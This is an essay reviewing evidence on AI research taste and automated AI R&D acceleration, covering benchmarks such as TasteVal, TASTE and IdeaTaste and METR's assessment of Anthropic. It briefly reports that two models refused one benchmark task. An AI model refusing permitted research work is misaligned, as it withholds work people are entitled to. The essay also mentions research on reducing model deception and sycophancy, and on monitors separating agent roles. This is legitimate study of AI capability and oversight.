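The two estimates support opposite conclusions, and the data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power on research as on training, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power on experiments as on final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may not have.

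Chan and colleagues also call the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in the largest models, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and further research could improve their extrapolation methods.

Taste can make up for a shortage of chips by letting researchers learn from smaller experiments. If a researcher can predict how a full-sized model would behave from one a thousandth of the size, the computing power for one full-sized experiment is enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model but treat it as fixed, which would be right if AI were no better than people at extrapolating. If AI learned to draw the same conclusions from models a ten-thousandth of the size, the company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. But chips would eventually become the limit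 unless this skill kept improving.

Scarce chips therefore slow every company down, but they also increase the advantage of good judgment. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 20 large experiments a month. If one idea in ten works, it finds two improvements. If better taste raises the success rate to one in four, it finds five. A company with unlimited chips could test every idea its agents proposed, so poor taste would slow it down much less. While AI's taste is weak, a chip shortage strengthens the constraint view, because faster coding doesn't allow more experiments. The shortage makes AI's taste more valuable once that taste is better than people's.

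### Limits on working in parallel

Even with more AI copies and more chips, a company couldn't do everything at once. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard models of automated research overlook this. He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find a change, make it, test it and then build on the result.

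AI research has the same problem. An experiment that depends on an earlier result has to wait for it, and extra chips allow more lines of research at once without making any single line shorter. A large population of AI researchers also has to avoid repeating work, learn from each other's results and combine them. At any given time, a company can make good use of only so many researchers. Better coordination tools raise that number, but the company has to develop them first.

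Trammell describes three possible outcomes after full automation. If the ability to organise parallel work grows at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual prediction of an explosion holds. If it grows more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion happens later. If it grows more slowly still, research may settle at a higher speed instead of accelerating indefinitely. Nobody has measured which outcome is most likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

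Copies of a model can share code and experiment records without years of training, so replacing people with AI might bring a large one-time gain. But copies of today's models tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred copies of Einstein could have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with one Bohr.

The time needed to train each new model sets another limit. In Burtsev's model, a company that does more research finishes each improvement cycle faster, but only until the wait for the next model takes up most of the cycle. If each new model multiplies an initial gain by 1.5 and takes six months to arrive, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however many researchers work on it. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can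 go.

These limits weaken the case for a very fast explosion driven by the number of AI researchers more than they weaken the case for one driven by taste, which Trammell treats as a separate way for automation to speed up research. The largest training runs can take three months or more. If a project needs four such runs, each planned from the results of the last, it takes at least a year, no matter how many agents work on it. If better judgment reduced the number of runs to two, the project could take six months.

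## How well AI designs and interprets experiments

Better judgment reduces the number of experiments a project needs, so one way to measure an AI's experimental taste is by the computing power it uses to match a human expert's result. Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research built their benchmark, TasteVal, on this idea and published results in October 2026.

When an AI does badly on a test that has it carry out a whole research project, it is hard to tell whether it chose poor experiments or wrote faulty code. Tests of judgment alone usually ask a model to rank finished papers or compare proposals, without any new experiments. TasteVal tests judgment separately from coding but still scores it by real results.

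### A Researcher and a Coder

Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight tasks secret so that solutions don't end up in a model's training data. The problem of choosing training text in nine languages is a published sample, not one of the eight. The actual tasks involve text and images, and include selecting training data, training language models from scratch, adapting existing models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts.

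The best possible numerical score on each task is far above what an expert can reach, which leaves room to measure better models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI research depends on are getting harder to measure.

Two agents work on each attempt. The model being tested acts as the Researcher, which describes experiments in words and reads reports of the results. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the numbers. Two AI monitors keep the roles apart. One rejects descriptions that dictate code or leave research decisions to the Coder, and the other rejects reports that interpret the results or suggest what to try next. The Researcher can see its score on a validation set, but a hidden test set determines its final score.

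An attempt can last up to 120 hours and use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time. Thinking doesn't count towards the 40 hours, so only the 120-hour limit restricts how long a model can think between experiments.

The human experts worked under the same limits as the models and used the same Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours before starting, and none could use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. Twenty models released between 2023 and 2026 usually made six attempts at each task.

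This comparison sets a high bar for the models, because it compares the average of a model's six attempts with the best of about three human attempts. Splitting the work between two agents might also have held the models back, since a Researcher can't look at the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those it got as a Researcher with a separate Coder.

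### Taste as saved computing power

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the experimental compute the expert baseline needs to reach a result divided by the compute a researcher needs to reach the same result. Suppose the best expert uses all 40 hours, and a model reaches the expert's final score after 20. The model's multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2. If another model spends 40 hours reaching a score that the expert passed after 10, its multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. The comparison always uses the lower of the two final scores, because that is the highest score both reached.

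Jaffe and Sherburn compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Claude Opus 5.0, then convert the results into multiples of the expert baseline. If they compared every model directly with the experts, all models that finished below the expert's first score would get the same multiplier, and a model would get no credit for improving beyond the expert's best score.

They also report a performance multiplier, which measures only how good the final result is. A deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert's final result scores 1, so a model halfway between them scores 0.5, however quickly it got there. The table shows both measures for some of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

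| Model | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| Expert baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
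| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3, which is like reaching the expert's 40-hour result in a little over 17 hours. Opus 5.0, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also scored above the expert baseline, but the intervals around their multipliers include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The best experts would have needed less than three hours to match what OpenAI's o1 achieved in 40.

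The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, but scoring every model on the other seven barely changed either result.

Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's score, because choosing different tasks would tend to move all the scores in the same direction. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0. The change coincides with the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December, though the data would also fit a break at another release around that time. Leaving out the two newest models still gives a doubling time of about three months.

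### Why final scores rose more slowly

The performance multiplier has grown much more slowly, even though both measures come from the same attempts. It has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no statistically significant change of pace in December 2025.

Two models can differ much more in their compute multipliers than in their final scores, because scores improve quickly at first and then level off. Suppose an expert scores 0.8 after 10 hours of computing time, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40, so that each doubling adds 0.1. A model that needs half as much computing time reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and 1.1 after 40. A model that needs a quarter as much reaches 1.2 after 40 hours. The second model's compute multiplier is twice the first's, but its final score is only 9% higher.

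As models approached the expert level, each gain in efficiency improved their final scores less. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose about ninefold and the performance multiplier about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, but the performance multiplier only about 1.6-fold.

This levelling-off might also explain part of the acceleration since December 2025. When scores have almost stopped rising, a slightly better result can count as a large saving in computing power. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this explanation directly, but one of their checks is consistent with it. They recalculated both measures as if every attempt had ended early, when scores were still rising fast. The shorter the attempts, the more slowly the compute multiplier doubled after the break and the faster the performance multiplier doubled. But with attempts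 of 10 hours or more, the compute multiplier's doubling time stayed between 1.7 and 5.0 months.

The compute multiplier favours the rapid view. It also suits the AI Futures Model better, because the model accounts separately for ideas becoming harder to find. Measuring taste by the slower growth in final scores would count some of that difficulty twice.

The final scores give more support to the constraint view. With the same 40 hours, the best model's improvement over the naive solution was only 14% larger than the expert's. An AI that reaches researchers' usual results in half the time may not help much if a company needs a result that its researchers can't reach at all.

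Newer models make better use of the later hours of an attempt. After the first 30 hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts improved on their best result so far, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often found one working solution and spent the rest of their time adjusting its settings.

### Mostly combinations of known methods

A model could get a high score by tuning a standard method or by inventing a new one. To see which the models did, Jaffe and Sherburn took 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and had Fable 5.0 compare them with the published literature. It sorted them into four classes:

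- **Tuned:** an existing recipe with adjusted settings.
- **Composed:** a new combination of published parts, each used much as published.
- **Modified:** at least one published part with a changed structure.
- **Invented:** at least one part that does not exist in the literature.

In the nine-language example, trying several learning rates would count as tuned. Combining a published spam filter with a published method of balancing languages would count as composed, and redesigning the filter to keep more of the scarce Zulu text would count as modified.

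None of the 540 submissions was classed as invented. Jaffe and Sherburn then checked about 1,600 more experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed experiments, and again found no inventions. Most submissions from weak attempts were tuned, while most from attempts that reached at least half the expert level were composed. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026.

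The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. This suggests that combining known ideas works well in 40 hours on one chip, or that 40 hours is too short for anyone to develop a new idea. The models' lack of inventions therefore doesn't show that they lack an ability the experts used. TasteVal can't show whether AI could come up with something as important as the transformer.

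These results support Clark's claim that AI can make progress through persistence and known methods. They also fit Cunningham and Shetty's model, in which AI agents make only the easy improvements. Jaffe and Sherburn say that progress on their benchmark has come mainly from shallow and moderately deep improvements, and that the trend may slow if further gains require new ideas.

### Telling a real improvement from chance

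The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied by chance. They then ignored any improvement in a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

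The experts also worked in smaller steps. They typically changed one thing per experiment, while Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and rarely stopped an experiment early unless something had broken. The best experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and cancelled about five, while Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and cancelled fewer than two. The experts also asked more questions about the Coder's progress, with a median of 28 per attempt. The models asked such questions in only 69% of their attempts, and the median among those was four.

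The best models scored above the experts despite these habits. The strongest models also usually chose to enter a submission that did well on the hidden test. TasteVal's scoring has little noise, so repeating experiments may have had limited benefit. On noisier problems, not repeating them could lead a model to keep useless changes and build later experiments on them.

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result may not need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models can do this, using 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. For each experiment, models saw a description of it and the earlier experiments and scores from the same attempt, then predicted its score. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the errors relative to the typical change from one score to the next.

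Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of about 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because training and scoring vary by chance. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two errors. Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and if the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

This progress looks far more gradual than a compute multiplier that doubles every three months. The two rates are on different scales and can't be compared directly, and a slightly better prediction might save a lot of computing power if it rules out a large experiment. Still, the difference suggests that models have improved much more at doing research efficiently than at predicting what will work.

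### Research without a clear score

In TasteVal, the Researcher can check its progress after every experiment against a score that closely resembles the final one. Researchers at AI companies often have to design their own measure of progress and may choose a misleading one. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four tasks. They told the Researcher that its work would be scored but hid the formula, the validation data and the scores.

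Hiding the score roughly halved the measured taste of both models. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had attempted only the versions with the score visible and would probably have done worse without it too, so the results likely understate how well the models would compare with experts under the same conditions.

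Both models built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and assembled a test from similar public data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a part of its training data that it had set aside, and the results often predicted the final score poorly. Choosing a good substitute for the real goal is an important part of experimental taste, and the newer model seems to have done it better here.

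These results give some support to the argument that AI struggles most where answers are hard to check. But the two models lost a similar proportion of their taste, so there is no evidence that taste improves more slowly when the score is hidden. If the loss stayed at about half and taste kept doubling every three months, three months of progress would make up for it.

### More thought for each experiment

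TasteVal also offers some evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. With the same number of chip hours, Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest thinking setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at its highest. The improvement therefore came from choosing and interpreting experiments more carefully.

Jaffe and Sherburn then tried to make Opus 5.0 think even more by requiring it, while an experiment was running, to keep generating tokens until it had produced 200,000 or the experiment had finished. On the six tasks used for this comparison, it needed 1.38 times less computing power than at the ordinary maximum setting, but cost 53% more. The 95% interval for the 1.38 figure was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

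If the gain is real, it equals about 1.4 months of progress at the recent rate. The model also behaved more like a careful scientist. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing a result and set out in advance when it would abandon an experiment, and it searched the literature more widely.

This result modestly supports the idea that extra thought can make up for scarce chips. But the test added only a little thinking compared with the 18 working years per experiment that AI 2027's superhuman coders might provide, and the benefit could level off long before that point.

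### From one chip to a research programme

Experimental taste on small problems may not carry over to large ones. TasteVal's experiments run on one chip and scoring usually takes less than 10 minutes, while the largest models train on many thousands of chips for months. TasteVal also doesn't test collaboration with other researchers or, most importantly, problem selection. If problem selection improves more slowly than experimental taste, the benchmark will overstate how quickly research taste as a whole is improving.

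TasteVal's tasks closely resemble the small, automatically scored ones that Greenblatt expects companies to use for training. If companies already train on such tasks, some of the recent improvement may come from practice, and it is uncertain how much that practice would help with large, slow projects. If they don't, taste may be improving as a by-product of general progress, as Jaffe and Sherburn suggest, and deliberate training could then speed it up.

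Defining taste as saved computing power also leaves out some of what researchers mean by the word, such as understanding why a method works. If a researcher spends ten of the 40 hours working that out, those hours count against them on TasteVal unless they lead to a better score in the same attempt. At a company, the explanation might save other teams hundreds of hours. A model that finds a good combination without understanding it gets full credit on the benchmark, but other researchers learn less from its result.

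Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline, but it may not match the best researchers in the field. The best of three people drawn at random is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the experts were typical researchers at AI companies, the AI Futures Model's factor of about 1.5 per standard deviation would make the baseline about 1.4 times as good as the median researcher. Opus 5.5 would then have about 3.2 times the median researcher's taste (2.3 × 1.4), below the 4 that Lifland and Kokotajlo assign to the very best. This estimate is rough, and the interval around Opus 5.5's score is wide enough that the true figure could be above or below 4.

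Other features of the test probably make it understate what AI can do. Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to find the instructions and tools that would get the best work from each model. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, while an expert's cost $9,123. For the price of one expert attempt, a company could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times and keep the best result.

The benchmark also measures progress on experiments run one after another, but AI companies run many at the same time. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI's advantage is probably growing faster when experiments run in parallel. If so, taste would be doubling more often than every three months, though the limits on parallel work that Trammell describes would still apply.

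There is some evidence that AI's ability to design studies improved at about the same time in a very different field. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4's designs only 9% of the time. From January 2026, almost all the leading models' designs beat Snyder's.

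The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which events outside anyone's control create a fair comparison. But nobody carried out the proposed studies, so a design that looked convincing could still fail because the data didn't exist or the comparison was unfair. Some of Snyder's papers were also decades old, so the models could use methods that researchers had developed since. Hall and Myers found that the models had improved much less at choosing questions, and their graders usually thought Snyder's questions were more worth answering.

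## How well AI judges ideas and chooses problems

Hall and Myers's graders could only read the research questions and say which they preferred. A question can't be scored quickly, because its value depends on results that may take years to arrive and on what the researchers would otherwise have done. Tests of this part of taste therefore need a substitute for the right answer. Most use experts' preferences or what other researchers later published and cited, and a few involve running the proposed experiments.

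### Agreement with experts

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. It started from 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred a question that might have motivated each proposal, then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 such questions. One question was what research would help when defences against hijacking an AI do well on benchmarks but fail against new kinds of attack.

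Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Working alone, they agreed with one another about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Pairs of researchers then discussed each batch of 15 proposals for an hour and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the discussion rose to 68% for judgments in which a researcher felt strongly confident, but stayed near chance for the rest.

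Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference counted as correct. A model read both proposals and the researchers' scoring guide, then estimated how likely each proposal was to be the preferred one. For the human comparison, Baig and colleagues used scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. Those scores agreed with the first researcher's preference 77% of the time, and 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

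The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41%. General ability made little difference. Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model, scored 56%, ahead of the much more capable Opus 5 at 51%.

Even the 60% score may be partly luck. Guessing on 92 pairs usually gives a score between 40% and 60%, and the best score among 19 independent guessers would average about 60%. But Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest thinking setting to 60% at its highest, and it improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. This pattern would be strange if it were guessing.

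Newer models have not done better. When Sarah Wang reran the test on three of them in November 2026, two scored near chance and the third, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance. However, its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had beaten the expert baseline on Jaffe and Sherburn's test of experimental taste.

### Where the models went wrong

Most models did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which five of them chose the experts' favourite, with the motivating question visible or hidden:

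| | Same question (18 pairs), visible | Same question, hidden | Different questions (74 pairs), visible | Different questions, hidden | All 92 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 31 | 47 | 69 | 61 | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 33 | 53 | 66 | 65 | 59 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 50 | 60 | 51 | 56 |
| Opus 5 | 22 | 39 | 52 | 59 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28 | 50 | 49 | 49 | 48 |
| Other researchers | 82 | – | 76 | – | 77 |

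The scoring guide given to the models included an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but they often did. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written explanations relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 percentage points on the same-question pairs, but there are only 18 of these pairs, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

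In a separate question, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The models' answers correlated with the experts' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. But the models' own preferences had almost nothing to do with novelty. They closely followed the models' judgments of which proposal was more important, and those judgments hardly matched the experts' choices.

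This mildly supports the rapid view. If models can already recognise a quality that experts reward, better instructions or training may be enough to get them to weight it correctly. The scoring guide helped Fable 5, which scored 46% without it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached 66% when it had both the guide and examples of the researchers' earlier judgments. But models given such examples often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

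Readers of *TASTE* questioned whether its comparison of models with people was fair. One pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, had discussed their judgments. One of the benchmark's creators accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 had used few tokens and could not search the web. This reader thought neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

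The researchers' low initial agreement is also a problem for the constraint view. If experienced people working alone can barely agree on which proposal is better, AI may not need very good judgment to replace them at this task. Haste explains some of the disagreement, as 17% of the disputes arose from misreading a proposal. But in 23% the researchers expected different things to work, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Senior researchers choosing projects in their own specialty, with more time, would presumably agree more often.

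In December 2025, Baig and colleagues also had a model write 40 proposals, picked the best two themselves and entered them in a real round of the fellowship. The selectors, who didn't know that an AI had written them, ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last. Nobody noticed anything odd about either. So by the end of 2025 AI could produce an average proposal when people chose from its output, though two entries are too few to show how often.

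### If the experts are wrong

A model with better taste than the experts can't get full marks on a test that uses their preferences as the answer key. If the experts are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each would have to pick the better proposal about 87% of the time for two of them to agree 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A perfect judge would then score about 87%, because it would lose a mark whenever the expert was wrong.

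On those assumptions the perfect judge would beat the other experts, but it might not if the experts share the same mistakes. If a fashion in the field led all of them to prefer the worse proposal in 30 pairs out of 100, they would agree with one another about those 30, and a perfect judge would be marked wrong on every one. Its score could be no higher than 70%, below the 77% that the researchers achieved.

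However, superior taste is unlikely to explain the scores on *TASTE*. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points, which should not happen to a model that can tell which idea is better. Fable 5's probabilities changed by only about four points, but hiding the motivating question raised its accuracy on same-question pairs from 31% to 47%, so its judgments also depended on something that had little to do with the merits of the ideas.

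### What researchers did next

Tests can avoid relying on a few experts by looking at which ideas the rest of the field took up. In *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), an early attempt, models read summaries of papers with the results removed and tried to predict which would do well by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. Mahajan and colleagues fitted a straight line to each paper's running total of citations and ranked the papers by slope. A paper with 10 citations after three months, 20 after six and 30 after nine would have a velocity of about 3.3 a month.

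To roughly estimate a superhuman score, the researchers let Gemini 2.5 Pro read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. With those hints, it scored 0.525. The researchers concluded that the leading models of 2025 did not have superhuman research taste, but thought it would be risky to say that the models' taste was clearly worse than people's.

*TastyBench* uses citation velocity because this measure needs no experts and gives some idea of how much a paper helped the field. But it measures attention as well as value. A paper from a famous laboratory or on a fashionable subject gathers citations quickly regardless of its merits, and a convenient dataset may gather more than a deep idea. Citation velocity also misses many of AI companies' most useful findings, because the companies keep them secret.

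Tong and colleagues argue in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) that models can acquire this kind of judgment. They also measure it by citations, as Baig and colleagues note, so a model that scores higher on this measure may be learning what is valuable, what is popular, or both. Jiang's *HindSight* (2026) similarly evaluates AI-generated research proposals by their future impact.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) tests whether AI would have proposed the research that people later did. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, using only the literature available in 2025. The benchmark scores each proposal by how closely it matches the papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models drew on as wide a range of earlier work as people did and took up the same tasks and methods, but they rarely proposed the specific approaches that researchers pursued.

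That is the opposite of what we would expect if choosing a direction were the hardest part for AI. It also seems to conflict with TasteVal, where the best models beat experts at designing experiments. One likely reason for the difference is that a model on TasteVal sees a score after every experiment and can recover from a bad first idea, while an *IdeaTaste* proposal gets no feedback. Popular directions are also easy to guess from the previous year's papers, so a model can match them without much judgment about what is worth doing.

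Experts then compared AI proposals with the 2026 papers without knowing which was which. The experts judged the AI proposals nearly as well presented but much less likely to succeed. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals with ideas that no human paper shared. If AI had better taste than the field, some of those ideas should have been opportunities that everyone else had missed, but the experts mostly thought they were just weaker.

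The reviewers could share their field's blind spots, so this doesn't rule out the AI having better taste. The comparison also favours people because researchers rarely publish ideas that fail. They had dropped many of their bad ideas before the experts saw the rest, while the AI had tested none of its own.

Waiting for real outcomes is also slow. By the time a benchmark has collected a year of citations, the developer will often have replaced the model being tested. TasteVal's compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. If problem selection improved at that rate, it would improve 16-fold during that year. Evaluators can get an answer sooner by testing new models on old papers, but the models may have learned from their training data which papers succeeded. Ideas that nobody pursued also have no outcomes to compare.

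### Testing every idea

Some experiments take so few resources that researchers can run them all, including the ones they would have rejected. In *rTaste* (2026), an AI agent reads a recent paper on language processing and its code, then proposes five such experiments. It predicts the result of each and says which it would choose. The evaluators then compare its predictions with the results of all five.

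The agents' predictions were more accurate than a base rate, which assumes that every experiment is as likely to succeed as the average one. But there was no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the one it had written first. An agent can beat the base rate by knowing that experiments based on one paper usually fail and those based on another usually work, even if it can't tell which of five ideas from the same paper is best.

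*rTaste* found that a team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent running on the same model. This is some evidence against the possibility, raised by a reader of *TASTE*, that the main thing missing from AI's judgment is debate among several agents. Debate might still help AI judge ideas, though, since that is a different task from proposing them.

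Anthropic's comparison of Claude's next steps with its researchers' own also relied on hindsight. Anthropic reported that Claude's steps improved on 64% of the researchers' weak moves and 20% of their strong ones. If weak and strong moves were equally common, replacing every human decision with Claude's would improve only about 42% of them. A researcher would benefit from Claude's advice only by recognising when to take it, which requires taste.

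AI has had much more success when it can test its ideas and keep the best. In August 2026, the same month as *TASTE*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten faults, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

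These agents didn't need to know in advance which of their ideas was best, because they could find out from measurements. People had also decided which faults mattered and how to measure them. One of the creators of *TASTE* says the study of these agents tests taste where results are easy to verify, and that it is uncertain how well such taste will carry over to problems where results are hard to verify. The same creator argues that if training on one hard-to-verify benchmark carried over easily to others, models would already be much stronger than they are.

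Results on problems with a clear measure may matter more for the speed of AI progress than results on *TASTE*. A company trying to build more capable models can measure much of what it wants, from training cost to benchmark scores. Safety research often concerns the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet, so there may be nothing to measure. AI could therefore speed up capabilities research while people still had to choose the directions for much of safety research.

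### New ideas in mathematics

The best evidence that AI can invent something new comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network in two, probably no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

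Jaffe and Sherburn had found no inventions among the models' work on TasteVal. The proof weakens the explanation that AI can only recombine what people have published.

The solution is much weaker evidence about whether AI would have picked the problem. The conjecture dates from 2002, and complexity theorists had spent two decades working out what would follow from it, so its importance was already clear. The other famous problems that AI solved that autumn had similar histories. Proposing a conjecture that occupies a field for 20 years takes a kind of taste that solving it does not require.

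Mathematics also has unusually reliable feedback. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, while a new method for training large models has no equivalent check. A failed attempt at a proof uses up only computing time. Baig and colleagues therefore treat mathematics as a field with clear standards of success, and mention an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry as an example.

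Proving a conjecture also involves choosing problems. Someone looking for a proof has to decide which special case to try first, which intermediate result would help and when to abandon a promising construction. A proof checker can't test whether those decisions were wise. An AI that makes them well has some of the judgment it would need to break a large research goal into useful questions.

An AI could also find a proof by trying so many routes that it rarely had to choose well, and the finished proof would look the same. Mathematicians may not care about the difference, but an AI company would, because each abandoned route in its own research could require another training run.

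## Whether AI research is already speeding up

How fast a company's models improve depends on every input to research, including ideas, code, experiments, chips and staff. If weak taste were already holding research back, a company could automate most of its coding without its models improving much faster. The most detailed outside evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026.

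### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews with staff and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

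Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other reasonable choices, such as a different assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks varies, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR found that most of these choices fit the data about equally well.

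The ratio also depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's normal rate was 13 points and the first period was unusually slow, the speed-up is about 1.5. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

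Scores for unreleased models also lie on the faster trend, which makes a lasting speed-up more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public models alone could also be explained by a single leap at Anthropic in spring 2026, with Mythos, followed by a return to its old pace. That would fit the constraint view, since AI might have taken over a batch of coding and then had nothing left to speed up.

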